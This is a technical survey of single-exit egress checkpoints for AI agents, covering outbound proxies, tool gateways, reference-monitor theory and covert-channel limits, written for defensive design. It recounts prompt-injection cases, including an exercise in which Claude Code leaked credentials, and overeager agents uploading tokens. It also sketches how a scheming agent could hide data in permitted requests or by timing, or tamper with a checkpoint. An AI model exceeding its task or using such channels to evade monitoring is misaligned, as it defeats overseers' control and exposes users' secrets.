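# Single-exit architectures for auditing what AI agents send to the outside world

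## An AI agent's routes to the outside world

A single-exit architecture sends everything that an AI agent transmits to the outside world through one controlled point, where software examines each request, allows or refuses it, and keeps a record. Security engineers call this point a chokepoint, though "checkpoint" is a plainer word. Anything that leaves the agent's environment is called egress, whether it is a network request, a message, an upload or even a lookup. The idea of a single exit is much older than AI agents, but agents have given it new uses because they run commands, hold credentials and contact outside services while nobody watches each step.

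### The agent, the harness and the tool call

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, describes an agent more briefly as "something that runs tools in a loop". The model produces only text, and the program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model, including the loop, the tools and the safety controls.

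The model interacts with the harness through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments. For instance, a call to a search tool might consist of the name "search" and the argument "otters". The harness runs the function and returns the result to the model as text, and the model then chooses the next step.

Suppose a shop's website shows wrong prices in foreign currencies, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent reads the code and runs the tests. It then installs a package for handling currencies and queries a web service that publishes exchange rates to check the format of its replies. Once the tests pass, it posts a comment describing the fix on the project's issue tracker.

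Three programs may do the sending here. For the installation, the harness starts a package manager, which contacts a public registry, downloads the package and often runs set-up code that the package's author wrote. The harness can use its own web tool to get the exchange rates. The comment may go through a separate tool server, which holds the password for the issue tracker and connects to the tracker directly. The harness and tool server usually communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets agents call tools on separate servers. Such servers are now common. In July 2026 the protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

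Steps like these are also harder to undo than changes to local files. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, explains that the harness copies each file before editing it and can restore the copy, but cannot undo actions on remote systems this way. Deleting the comment does not help if it contains a password that a stranger has already read.

### How an action gets out

The simplest route is a direct network connection. Any program the agent starts can try to open one, and the agent can write a new program if no existing one will do. A common first measure is to set environment variables that point programs to an outbound proxy, a server that makes network requests on the agent's behalf and can therefore inspect them. simedw's *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* explains that this is too weak because programs follow the variables only by convention, and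 one that ignores them connects straight to its destination. The remedy is to make the network reject traffic to any address except the proxy's. Claude Code's optional sandbox, a restricted environment for shell commands, works on the same principle. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command on Linux runs in a network compartment with no outside connection, so a program that ignores the proxy settings fails to connect.

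Tool servers make their own connections, which a proxy around the agent's shell commands does not cover. In Claude Code, for example, local MCP servers and the built-in web tools run outside the sandbox, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains does not limit the tool that fetches web pages. In the currency example, the sandbox proxy would handle the package installation but not the exchange-rate query or the issue comment. The harness can check those two with its separate permission rules, but no single component would then have a record of all three. Anthropic advises users who want one boundary to run the whole harness inside a container or virtual machine. That boundary still does not cover a tool server on somebody else's computer, which can contact other systems after it receives the call.

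Name lookups are easier to overlook. Before a program can connect to a named site, it asks the domain name system, the internet's directory, for the site's numerical address. This request may reach a server that the name's owner controls, so the requested name can carry information out even if the program never connects to the site. This makes the lookup a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. The system simedw describes removes lookups from the agent's environment, and the proxy resolves names itself.

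Many companies also run shared internal services that fetch things on request. The currency package, for example, might come from an internal package server, which downloads it from the public registry the first time someone requests it. The agent connects only to the package server, which makes the outside connection itself. The agent's request can therefore have an effect outside the company without breaking a rule that forbids the agent to contact the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in the company's research infrastructure reached the internet through such a service.

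Finally, an agent can send data through a job that runs later, such as a background process or a script scheduled for midnight. The harness checks the tool call that creates the job, but that call has returned by the time the job sends anything, and there is no new tool call to check. If the job runs inside the agent's environment, a network proxy would still catch the traffic, though the request may be hard to attribute to the agent that caused it.

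Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) divide the routes more finely in *guardscope*, into 15 paths. They start from the observation that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed.

### Four reasons to watch the exit

Anthropic has built a mode of Claude Code in which a second model reviews actions before the harness runs them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and each places different requirements on a checkpoint.

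One is honest error, where the agent misjudges how far an action's effects reach. It treats a shared resource as a test copy, or a public issue tracker as an internal one. In the currency example, it might paste an error log containing customers' addresses into a comment that anyone can read. Because the request isn't disguised, fairly simple checks can catch it if the checkpoint can read the content and has correct information about who can see the destination.

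Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. *Agent internet access*, part of OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, includes an example in which the agent runs a script supplied by an attacker. The script sends the latest commit message, a developer's note on a code change, to the attacker's server. In this kind of attack, the attacker chooses the destination and may disguise the content. Restricting where the agent can send data is a good defence unless the attacker can collect the data at a permitted destination.

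The instructions may even arrive through the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like routine work but also told Claude to send out cloud credentials, which it did in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, a defence that compares actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented the leak: egress controls that block the transmission regardless of intent, and file restrictions that keep the credentials out of reach.

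An agent may also exceed its instructions to finish a task. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and considers it hard to catch, because the agent is trying to help and its steps look like sensible problem-solving. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In another case, an agent prepared to put a script on an outside code-sharing service to share it for debugging. A checkpoint can't judge such requests without information about what the user authorized, which an ordinary web request does not contain. Because the token went to another machine inside the company, a checkpoint at the company's border would have had no traffic to inspect, though one at the edge of the agent's own environment could have stopped the upload.

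An agent might also work against its overseers to pursue its own goal. When Anthropic described the new mode, it wrote that it did not see this in practice, although it tested every released model for it. Such an agent would have reason to look for a second exit, hide data in permitted traffic, and tamper with the checkpoint or its log. This makes it the hardest case to design for, and a list of forbidden sites that is good enough against honest mistakes offers very little protection against it.

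Anthropic holds that blocking the action is the right defence in all four cases. An advantage of egress controls is that they can do this without anyone first establishing the motive. But a person or a rule still has to recognize the action as dangerous, and a rule written for careless agents may fail against an adversary.

### What the checkpoint can read

Most designs start from default deny, a rule that blocks every destination not explicitly allowed. The list of allowed domains in Claude Code's sandbox starts empty. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex has no network access on a developer's own machine until the user enables it. For the currency task, the developer would have to allow the package registry, the exchange-rate service and the issue tracker.

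A short allowlist like this permits more than it seems to. An agent with permission to reach the issue tracker can post issues as well as read them, perhaps in a stranger's project. After files left one of its products through a domain that the allowlist correctly permitted, Anthropic came to regard each entry as granting access to every function the destination offers.

The checkpoint has to read a request to distinguish one use of a site from another, and encryption normally prevents this. Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts web traffic between the program and the site. A simple firewall along the way can read the numerical address, the port, the amount of data and often the site's name. It cannot read the page requested, the text of a comment, the password sent with it, or the method, which is the part of a web request that indicates whether it asks for data or submits some. As simedw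 remarks, a firewall cannot distinguish a push to a public code repository from a push to a private one.

The usual solution is TLS interception, in which a proxy decrypts the traffic, reads it, and encrypts it again for the destination. A program would normally reject such a connection, because the proxy cannot prove that it is the destination site. The operator therefore installs the company's own certificate authority in the agent's environment, and the proxy uses it to issue a certificate for each site as needed. This takes some work, since different programming languages keep their lists of trusted authorities in different places. Some programs accept only one particular certificate and will reject the proxy regardless. Partly for these reasons, practice varies. V7, the company whose system simedw describes, decrypts the traffic, while the proxy in Claude Code's sandbox by default checks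 only the hostname and does not decrypt the traffic.

### Recording, alerting, holding and blocking

A checkpoint that has examined a request can respond in several ways, the mildest of which is to record the request and let it through. Investigators can then consult the entry later. OpenAI (2026) describes how it runs Codex internally and lists user prompts, tool results and the proxy's decisions to allow or deny a connection among the events it records. The company notes that ordinary security logs show that a process started or a connection was attempted, but not why. Yet even a good log may contain nothing suspicious. Anthropic warns that if injected text has steered the agent into sending data out by a permitted route, the log shows only a successful, authorized call.

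An alert usually flags a request after the agent has sent it. At OpenAI, when security software on a computer reports unusual behaviour by Codex, another AI agent reads the logs and passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether it was expected behaviour, a harmless mistake or something worse. This review can limit the damage from a long series of actions, but it cannot recover a password that has already been sent.

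Holding a request for approval stops it before it is sent. OpenAI's internal policy for Codex allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The weakness of this approach is that the person approving may not check carefully. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each as the number grew. Most requests are presumably harmless, so the high acceptance rate alone doesn't show that the approvals were wrong, but it suggests that a checkpoint should hold few requests if people are to consider each one carefully. When Anthropic added a sandbox that lets commands run freely within fixed limits, the number of prompts fell by 84%.

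Blocking needs no human attention at the moment of decision, but it also stops some legitimate work. An agent that is refused will often try something else. When Claude Code's reviewing model refuses an action, it returns an instruction to find a safer path and not to route around the block. After three refusals in a row or twenty in total, the harness stops the agent and prompts the user. The agent's next attempt may be harmless, such as choosing a different package, but it may also be a search for an unguarded route. Refusing a request at one exit therefore achieves little if there are others.

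### One exit or many

With a single exit, every route leads through one component, so auditors can look there for everything the agent sends. In July 2026, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which looks after much open-source infrastructure software, published a design in which firewall rules drop all traffic that does not go through the proxy, "so there is no second path", and the proxy logs every request. The boundary then does not depend on the agent's cooperation. simedw also lists practical benefits, including one place to set policy for each run and trace what happened.

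If the proxy decrypts traffic, it can read everything the agents send. It often holds their credentials too. In V7's system, the agent receives only placeholder passwords and the proxy inserts the real ones on the way out, so an agent under an attacker's influence has no real password to give away. But an attacker who takes over the proxy may get the passwords of every agent behind it. Because there is no other way out, a fault in the proxy stops all the agents' outside work at once, and an error in its rules may let data out from any of them.

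CNCF acknowledges that the proxy in its design is one more component to secure and monitor, and that no one can tell what an agent intends by controlling the network. There is some evidence that the proxy can be a weak point in practice. In the case of the files that left through a permitted domain, the standard isolation software worked, and Anthropic identified its own custom-built proxy as the part that failed. One company's experience cannot establish how often this happens, and Anthropic fixed the fault by adding another proxy that inspects traffic more closely. Whether a single exit helps people oversee agents more than it concentrates risk in one component depends on how many of the routes actually lead through it and how well it withstands attack.

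## Theory: what a single checkpoint can and cannot guarantee

Computer scientists worked out much of the theory of checkpoints in the 1970s, when organizations began to share large computers among people who did not all trust one another. Their results apply to programs in general, including AI agents. They describe what a checkpoint needs to be reliable, and also the leaks that even a flawless checkpoint may miss because the information leaves inside requests that the rules allow.

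### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to work on the same machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on how to do this safely. The panel assumed that one of the users might be malicious and could write and run programs. It proposed building systems around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a file, device or program against a list of what the user may do.

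Anderson set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because a monitor that a user can alter protects nothing. It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standards. The mechanism must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

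Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, met none of these requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which amounted to a simple reference monitor. But to read from a device, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. The operating system could not itself qualify as the monitor because, with its supporting software, it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Several penetration exercises had also succeeded against it.

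In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) turned "always invoked" into the general design principle of complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object. The principle covers start-up, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. It also requires a foolproof way to identify who made each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

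### A coding agent's proxy against the three requirements

The outbound proxy in the currency task was always invoked for the agent's shell commands, but not for the agent as a whole, because the web tool and the tool server bypassed it.

A tool gateway, a server between the harness and its tools that checks and records tool calls, has a different blind spot. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor at the edge of the agent's isolated environment, points out that monitors at the tool level receive only the actions an agent declares. A call to run a script may not mention the connections the script will open. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a gateway that provides complete mediation as the only proxy between the model and its tool server, but this holds only if the deployment has no other path. Real agents do have such paths. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that three command-line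 agents enforced file restrictions in one tool but not in another.

Complete mediation also concerns how often the proxy checks. A proxy that checks only hostnames decides once, when a program opens a connection, and then passes whatever the program sends over it. That decision may cover hundreds of requests, and Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted reusing a remembered result in this way. A decrypting proxy can check each request separately. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle in both directions, with a firewall that examines what the agent and outside services send each other.

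Start-up and recovery are easy to forget. If the agent's environment starts before the network rules are in place, or if traffic flows freely while the proxy restarts, the agent has an unguarded exit for a few seconds. Default deny makes such mistakes easier to notice. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that an error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block something legitimate, so somebody soon complains, while an error in one that lists forbidden things tends to let something through, which may never be noticed in normal use.

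The proxy does better on tamper-proofness, because it can run on a different machine from the agent. *Ring-0 by Default* argues that only defences outside the model can be both tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. An instruction in the prompt not to send secrets does not qualify, since an attacker may be able to add text to the same prompt. But even with a separate proxy, an agent with cloud administration rights might be able to change the proxy's rules without touching the proxy itself. The proxy also processes data that the agent has written, so a bug in the proxy's code may give an attacker a way in. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a monitor on every tool call and concedes that this design is only partially tamper-proof.

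Verification is the hardest requirement for a proxy that reads traffic. Code that compares a hostname with a list can be very short. To read the request itself, the proxy must also handle encryption, issue certificates and interpret several versions of the web's protocols, and researchers have found serious flaws in commercial products that do this. The more the proxy can read, the more code somebody has to verify. The monitor in *Scan the Skill* has the opposite problem. It bases its decision on a single string, which makes it easy to analyse, but *Scan the Skill* acknowledges that an adversary can get around so simple a test.

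Mathematical proof can let people trust more code than they otherwise could, as the developers of the seL4 operating system kernel showed. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor for tool calls whose central functions carry proofs in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. The compiler, the surrounding software and the descriptions of what each tool does are still trusted without proof. If an attacker has corrupted the company's address book, for instance, the monitor may apply its policy correctly and still approve a message to the wrong person. It also cannot enforce a rule that the policy's author forgot to write.

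*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that having a language model write the policy strains the verification requirement, even if a simple program enforces it. When a model also makes the decisions, as in Claude Code's auto mode, people can measure how often it errs but cannot test it completely in Anderson's sense.

### The confinement problem

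An agent may still be able to leak information through a proxy that meets all three requirements. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a service program owned by someone else. The customer wants the program to do its work without passing the data to the program's owner. But the owner must receive a copy of the bill, and the program can encode some of the data in it. A coding agent that reads private files and posts public comments could leak data in a similar way.

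Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels use something the program can write and an outsider can later read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are meant to carry information but can also carry extra information. Covert channels are not meant for communication. For example, a program can send a signal by making the computer run slower or faster while another program times it. Later writers use the term more broadly. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, applies it to data hidden in an ordinary-looking message to a permitted destination. Neither an allowlist nor a scanner that searches for known secrets would stop such a message.

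Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson considered this impractical. A less drastic rule allows it to call programs that the customer trusts, and requires every other program it calls to be confined too. For the remaining channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer determines what goes into them. For instance, the customer could calculate the bill, and the service could accept or reject it. Masking requires finding the channels first, and Lampson doubted there was any rigorous way to find them all in a system "of even moderate complexity". If the customer is willing to accept some leakage, a less demanding option is to limit how much information the channels can carry.

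### How much a permitted route can carry

That limit is easy to calculate for a simple case. Suppose the proxy lets an agent make 10,000 requests a day to a documentation site with 1,024 pages, and an accomplice can read the site's access log. If the agent can freely choose a page each time, each choice carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one page among 1,024. A day's requests can therefore carry 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, while the proxy's log contains only valid requests to a permitted site.

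N requests with M choices each can carry at most N × log₂ M bits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses the same principle to limit how fast an attacker can smuggle data out of a server that runs a language model. There, the bound depends on how many different words or word fragments the server may output at each position. The formula gives only a ceiling, and an honest agent that chooses pages for its work sends no hidden message.

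Twelve and a half kilobytes a day is about 2,000 words of plain English. At that rate, sending a terabyte, a plausible size for the weights of a large language model, would take around 220,000 years. A 256-bit encryption key would need only 26 requests. The ceiling therefore protects large collections of data well but short secrets poorly. Rate limits and fixed request formats lower the ceiling further, as these figures for evenly spaced requests show.

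| Requests a day | Choices per request | Bits per request | Ceiling per day | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,024 | 10 | 12.5 kilobytes | 4 minutes |
| 10,000 | 16 | 4 | 5 kilobytes | 9 minutes |
| 100 | 1,024 | 10 | 125 bytes | 6 hours |
| 100 | 16 | 4 | 50 bytes | 15 hours |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 12.5 bytes | 2.6 days |

Cutting the number of requests by 99% lowers the ceiling by 99%, but cutting the number of pages from 1,024 to 16, a reduction of more than 98%, lowers it by only 60%, because capacity grows with the logarithm of the number of choices. Both measures make the agent less useful. With 16 pages, it may be unable to look up an unfamiliar error message, and a limit of 100 requests could interrupt the installation of a single large package.

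Fixed formats interfere less with tasks that need little freedom. If the exchange-rate service covers 150 currencies and the agent can ask for any pair in either direction, there are 22,350 possible requests, so each can carry 14.4 bits, more than the choice of a documentation page. If the shop uses only five of these pairs, the proxy can refuse the rest, and each request then carries at most 2.3 bits. A comment on an issue tracker is much harder to restrict because its purpose is to say something new. Metere's monitor can have a language model rephrase outgoing messages, which discards the sender's choice of words but may lose some meaning. If that model is unavailable, the monitor lets messages out without rephrasing them, so work continues without this protection.

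Timing adds to the total. At 10,000 requests a day, the agent makes one about every eight seconds. If it can choose the exact second and the accomplice can observe it, each request carries another three bits, and the ceiling rises to about 16 kilobytes a day. Random delays reduce this channel, but Metere explains that only releasing requests on a fixed schedule closes it. Such a schedule would take 43 minutes to release the requests for a 300-file package. The proxy would also need to send dummy requests whenever the agent had nothing to send, because otherwise the agent could still communicate one bit by sending something or staying silent.

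*AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, combines several of these measures. It groups outgoing requests into fixed time windows, pads outputs to standard sizes and restricts sensitive ones to templates. Its stated aim is to reduce covert channels to a small risk that people can monitor, since it cannot eliminate them.

Lampson's masking offers a better trade-off for material that the agent only reads. The proxy can copy the whole documentation site every night and serve pages from the copy. The agent can then read any of the 1,024 pages without its choice leaving the company. The copy takes up storage, and its pages may be slightly outdated. The internal package server described earlier does not hide the agent's choice, because it passes that choice on to the public registry.

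Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limiting how much information leaks does not necessarily limit the harm, because a sender who understands the data can pick out the most damaging fact. A single bit may be enough to reveal whether a person has a particular diagnosis. According to Schroeder de Witt, a capacity limit supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender does not act strategically, the sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact, or the remaining capacity is too small to convey such a fact.

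This argument is conceptual and does not establish how often agents behave this way. Capacity limits are still useful when the harm depends on leaking many bits, as with a customer database or a model's weights. But prompt injection makes leaking a single damaging fact more realistic than it might seem. The attacker's text can specify both the question and how to signal the answer, so the agent does not have to devise its own code.

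### What a monitor can enforce

Even a checkpoint with unlimited access to the agent's traffic could not enforce every kind of rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied mechanisms, such as reference monitors and firewalls, that watch a single run of a program and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Schneider proved that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a specified bad thing never happens.

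A rule is a safety property if it meets three conditions. Whether a run breaks the rule must not depend on what other runs would have done. Once a partial run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right. And every run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps, so that there is a definite point at which to stop it. Default deny is a safety property, since a run breaks it by sending a request to an unlisted site. Another example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs just two states to enforce this ban. It starts in a state that permits sending, and moves permanently to one that does not when the program reads a file.

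Some reasonable demands fall outside this class. No monitor of this kind can guarantee that a program will eventually get access to a resource, because however long the program has waited, access might still come. A rule that it must get access within ten seconds is a safety property, because the rule is broken once ten seconds pass without access. A monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can prevent the forbidden step.

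Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends this analysis to agents whose actions cannot be undone. For example, a rule might require that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. A monitor can enforce this rule if it can hold the payment until the confirmation appears, but a gate that must approve or refuse the payment immediately cannot, because it has no way to recall the money if no confirmation comes. Ray shows that such a gate can exactly enforce spending caps and bans on sending anything after a user withdraws permission.

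A checkpoint enforces rules about meaning with less certainty. To stop an agent from emailing personal information to strangers, it must recognize personal information, and any classifier will sometimes be wrong. Ray uses a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to show that for each rate of missed violations there is a lowest achievable rate of false blocks. Combining several classifiers cannot improve on that minimum if they all use the same information. A checkpoint that also has the user's original request may do better than one with only the network traffic. The result assumes that blocking does not change what the agent tries next, but it often does. In those cases, the classifier's scores on a fixed set of examples may not predict how well the whole system works.

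### Why secrecy is different

The most natural requirement for an exit is that no secret should influence what goes out. Computer scientists call a precise version of this noninterference, and it is not a safety property. Suppose an agent reads in a file that a company will accept a takeover offer, and then opens page 7 of a manual. If it would have opened page 7 regardless of the company's answer, it has leaked nothing. But if it would have opened page 8 for a no, anyone who knows the signal can tell that the answer is yes. The logs are identical in both cases, so an auditor can't distinguish them without knowing what the agent would have done if the answer had been no.

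There is also a short argument that no rule about single runs can capture this demand. If every run in a set obeys such a rule, so does every run in any subset. A system that can produce every combination of secret and output reveals nothing about the secret through its output. If we keep only the runs in which the output equals the secret, the output reveals the secret exactly. Yet this second system obeys every single-run rule that the first one obeys, because all its runs were possible in the first. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the name "hyperproperty" for rules about a system's whole set of possible runs. All the information-flow policies examined in the paper were hyperproperties that could not be reduced to rules about single runs.

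Testing the agent many times with different secrets can provide some of the missing evidence. But *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a finite set of test runs cannot settle the question when an attacker can supply any text for the agent to read. The safe and leaking versions of an agent's instructions may look the same to a reviewer who examines them before use.

In practice, a monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy. For example, if an agent can send nothing after it reads a confidential file, the file cannot influence any message. Schneider notes that all monitors which claim to prevent information flow rely on such substitutes. These substitutes also forbid harmless behaviour. Under this rule, the agent in the currency task could not comment on its fix after reading the company's private code.

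Information-flow tracking lets the checkpoint make less crude decisions by taking into account where content came from. It attaches labels to sensitive data and carries them along as programs copy and combine the data. If the agent copies customer records into a file called "notes" and uploads that file an hour later, a check on the upload alone may find nothing wrong, but a tracker would find the label. An early system called ADEPT, which Saltzer and Schroeder mention, gave each output the highest classification of anything the program had read.

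*Tether* (2026) applies the idea to agents that run arbitrary commands. It infers what each action did from its observed effects, including network calls made inside a script, and passes labels from sources to destinations over any number of steps. Its rules are written in Lean, so developers can prove that together they guarantee a broader property, such as no network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. The proof covers only the rules, so the protection still depends on labelling files and observing effects correctly.

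Label tracking is weakest at the language model, because anything the model writes may depend on anything it has read. Once the model has read sensitive data, a cautious tracker must therefore label all its later output as sensitive, which brings back the problem of blocking too much. Li and colleagues' system, PACE, also compares outgoing text with registered secret values and some encoded forms of them. This catches direct copies but misses secrets that the agent has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces. The proofs for PACE apply to a strict configuration that keeps every required block in place, but the experiments used a more permissive one that could restore blocked calls.

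An agent can also leak a secret through its choices, which leave even less trace than paraphrases. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) observes that Fides, an information-flow tracker for agents, prevents explicit leaks of secret data but not implicit ones, in which the secret affects what the agent decides to do. An agent that opens page 7 or page 8 depending on a secret in a file reveals something about the secret without copying any of it. Withholding the file from any agent that does not need it is a surer remedy, and follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege.

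### One checkpoint against several

The classic principles give reasons both for and against concentrating control in one place. Anderson recommended putting the security functions in one or a few program modules, which trustworthy people could build and verify. In the same report, he warned that gathering data and control systems in one computer made it an unusually attractive target. Saltzer and Schroeder favoured small, simple mechanisms, but also advised minimizing mechanisms that all users depend on, because a mistake in one can harm everyone.

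A simple model, with probabilities invented for illustration, helps to compare the options. Suppose that a company has twenty separate exits, each with a 2% chance of being unwatched because someone forgot a rule or never installed the check. If these lapses are independent, the chance of at least one gap is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Suppose instead that the company has a single exit, with a 5% chance that an attacker compromises it. A compromise would then put everything at risk at once.

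Whether one exit is safer than twenty depends on whether the agent is looking for a gap. A careless agent that sends a password by mistake through one of the twenty exits at random has a 2% chance of using an unwatched one, compared with 5% at the single exit. An adversary who can try all twenty has a 33% chance of finding at least one unwatched. Even with three exits, the adversary's chance would be 5.9%. For twenty exits to match the single one against this adversary, the chance of a lapse at each would have to fall to about one in 390.

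Suppose every request has to pass two checkpoints in series, each with a 5% chance of failure. If the failures are independent, both checkpoints fail together 0.25% of the time. But the checkpoints may share an encryption library, an administrator or a mistaken rule. If a fifth of each checkpoint's failures come from a cause that disables both, that shared cause has a probability of 1%, and the separate causes coincide with a probability of 4% × 4%, or 0.16%. Both checkpoints then fail together about 1.2% of the time, almost five times as often as if their failures were independent.

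Shared causes account for most of that 1.2%, so making the two checkpoints different matters more than making each a little better. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a related principle, separation of privilege, in which a lock needs two keys held by different programs, people or organizations. Two copies of the same proxy under the same administrator would provide little of that protection.

A second checkpoint can increase the risk of exposure. If both proxies decrypt the traffic and hold the agents' passwords, an attacker needs to compromise only one to read them. If each proxy has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is nearly 10%. An outer firewall that checks only destinations and holds no passwords avoids this problem. It can stop a compromised inner proxy from contacting an unlisted site, but it cannot detect whether that proxy is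 sending secrets to a permitted one.

The model gives only probabilities and leaves out how severe each failure would be. An unwatched exit that one agent uses to look up exchange rates is much less serious than a compromised proxy with the passwords of a thousand agents. The model also treats the risks as fixed, whereas an adversary will pick the weakest point and put more effort into a target that offers more. A single exit that protects more agents each year may therefore become more likely to face a capable attack, even if its software stays the same. The 5% figure also applies only if there is no other exit, and any forgotten route adds to it.

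Adding a second checkpoint also reduces availability. If each checkpoint is out of service 1% of the time and blocks all traffic while it is down, two in series block the agents' outside work about 2% of the time. Two checkpoints also refuse anything that either would refuse, because monitors in tandem enforce all their rules together, as Schneider showed. An operator who finds these interruptions too disruptive may configure the proxies to let traffic through when they fail. The agents can then keep working during an outage, but nothing checks what they send.

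## System designs: outbound proxies and tool gateways

Builders have applied these principles in two kinds of checkpoint. An outbound proxy handles network requests, and a tool gateway handles tool calls. In the currency task, the exchange-rate query can go through a proxy and the comment on the issue tracker through a gateway.

### The path of a web request

Suppose the developer runs the whole harness in a container, and the agent writes a short script to fetch the current euro exchange rate. The service charges for access, so each request must include a secret key.

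The script could ignore the environment variables that point to the proxy, so the network must provide no other way out. simedw describes how to use Docker, a program for running containers, to put the agent on an internal network with no outside route and connect only the proxy to both that network and the internet. But the container still has a name-lookup service, and the agent may be able to reach other services on the host machine. V7 therefore adds firewall rules for each agent run that allow traffic only to the proxy's address and port and drop everything else. V7 also turns off IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, because rules written for the older system do not apply to it. These measures assume that the agent lacks permission to change the host's network settings.

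According to GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, the company's firewall for agents uses operating system rules to redirect traffic to a proxy instead of rejecting it, so programs need no proxy settings. An attacker would have to defeat the host's rules, the container's rules and the proxy's list of domains to get data out. But these layers run on one machine and come from one project, so their failures may not be independent.

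Some designs rely on the variables. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* documents a proxy for Hermes, an open-source agent, and states that the proxy cannot intercept programs that ignore the proxy settings. Such a program could send out the shop's code but not the keys that the proxy protects, because the container never holds those keys.

V7's proxy itself then looks up the numerical address of the exchange-rate service. If the agent did its own lookups, the proxy might approve a name without checking which machine it led to. An allowed name can lead to a machine inside the company, or to a cloud provider's metadata service, which issues temporary passwords for the cloud account. The proxy refuses all non-public addresses. It then connects to the address it checked, even if the name has since been pointed to a different one.

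Coding agents differ in which internal addresses they block. Since version 2.1.284, the proxy in Claude Code's sandbox has blocked hostnames that resolve only to the user's own machine or to a metadata service, but it lets through allowed hostnames on the user's company network. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which documents Codex's network rules, describes a stricter default that also blocks hostnames that resolve to private addresses.

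The proxy must also identify whose request it is handling, because V7 uses one proxy for many customers' agents. Each run has a token, which programs send to the proxy when they request a connection. The token identifies the customer and the run's rights, and the proxy uses it to choose the list of allowed domains. The agent can read its own token, but the token soon expires.

To read the request, the proxy has to intercept the encrypted connection. The script first sends the proxy a short message naming the host it wants, and the proxy checks that host against the allowlist. The proxy then presents a certificate for the service, signed by the company's own certificate authority, decrypts the script's request and opens a second encrypted connection to the real service. The script now depends on the proxy to check that the service is genuine, which is one of the security drawbacks of interception.

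Anyone with the certificate authority's private key could create certificates that the agent's programs trust. Nous Research keeps this key on the host, readable only by its owner, and gives the container only the public certificate. V7 sets five variables so that different languages and tools trust the certificate, and programs not covered by these variables report an error. simedw observes that agents are good at finding the tempting fix of turning off certificate checking, and that this habit can end up in the code they write. Anthropic's Claude Code itself reads the operating system's list of trusted authorities, so the standard installation needs no further settings once a company has added its certificate there.

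The proxy can now compare the whole request with its rules. The simplest rules concern the host. In Codex, a rule that denies a domain overrides one that allows it, and a profile with no allowed domains blocks them all. Rules can also restrict the HTTP method. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a limited mode that permits only methods meant for reading, even at allowed domains, although the proxy must decrypt encrypted traffic to see the method. Willison thought a similar option in the cloud version of Codex was wise, because any of the 71 package sites on its default allowlist might offer a way to leak data. A read request can still carry information in the choice of page, as in the earlier example of the documentation site.

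A proxy that also uses the path and body can apply rules to particular operations. For example, V7's proxy can let an agent read public code repositories but block it from writing to private ones. A proxy can also scan the body for sensitive data, as data loss prevention tools do.

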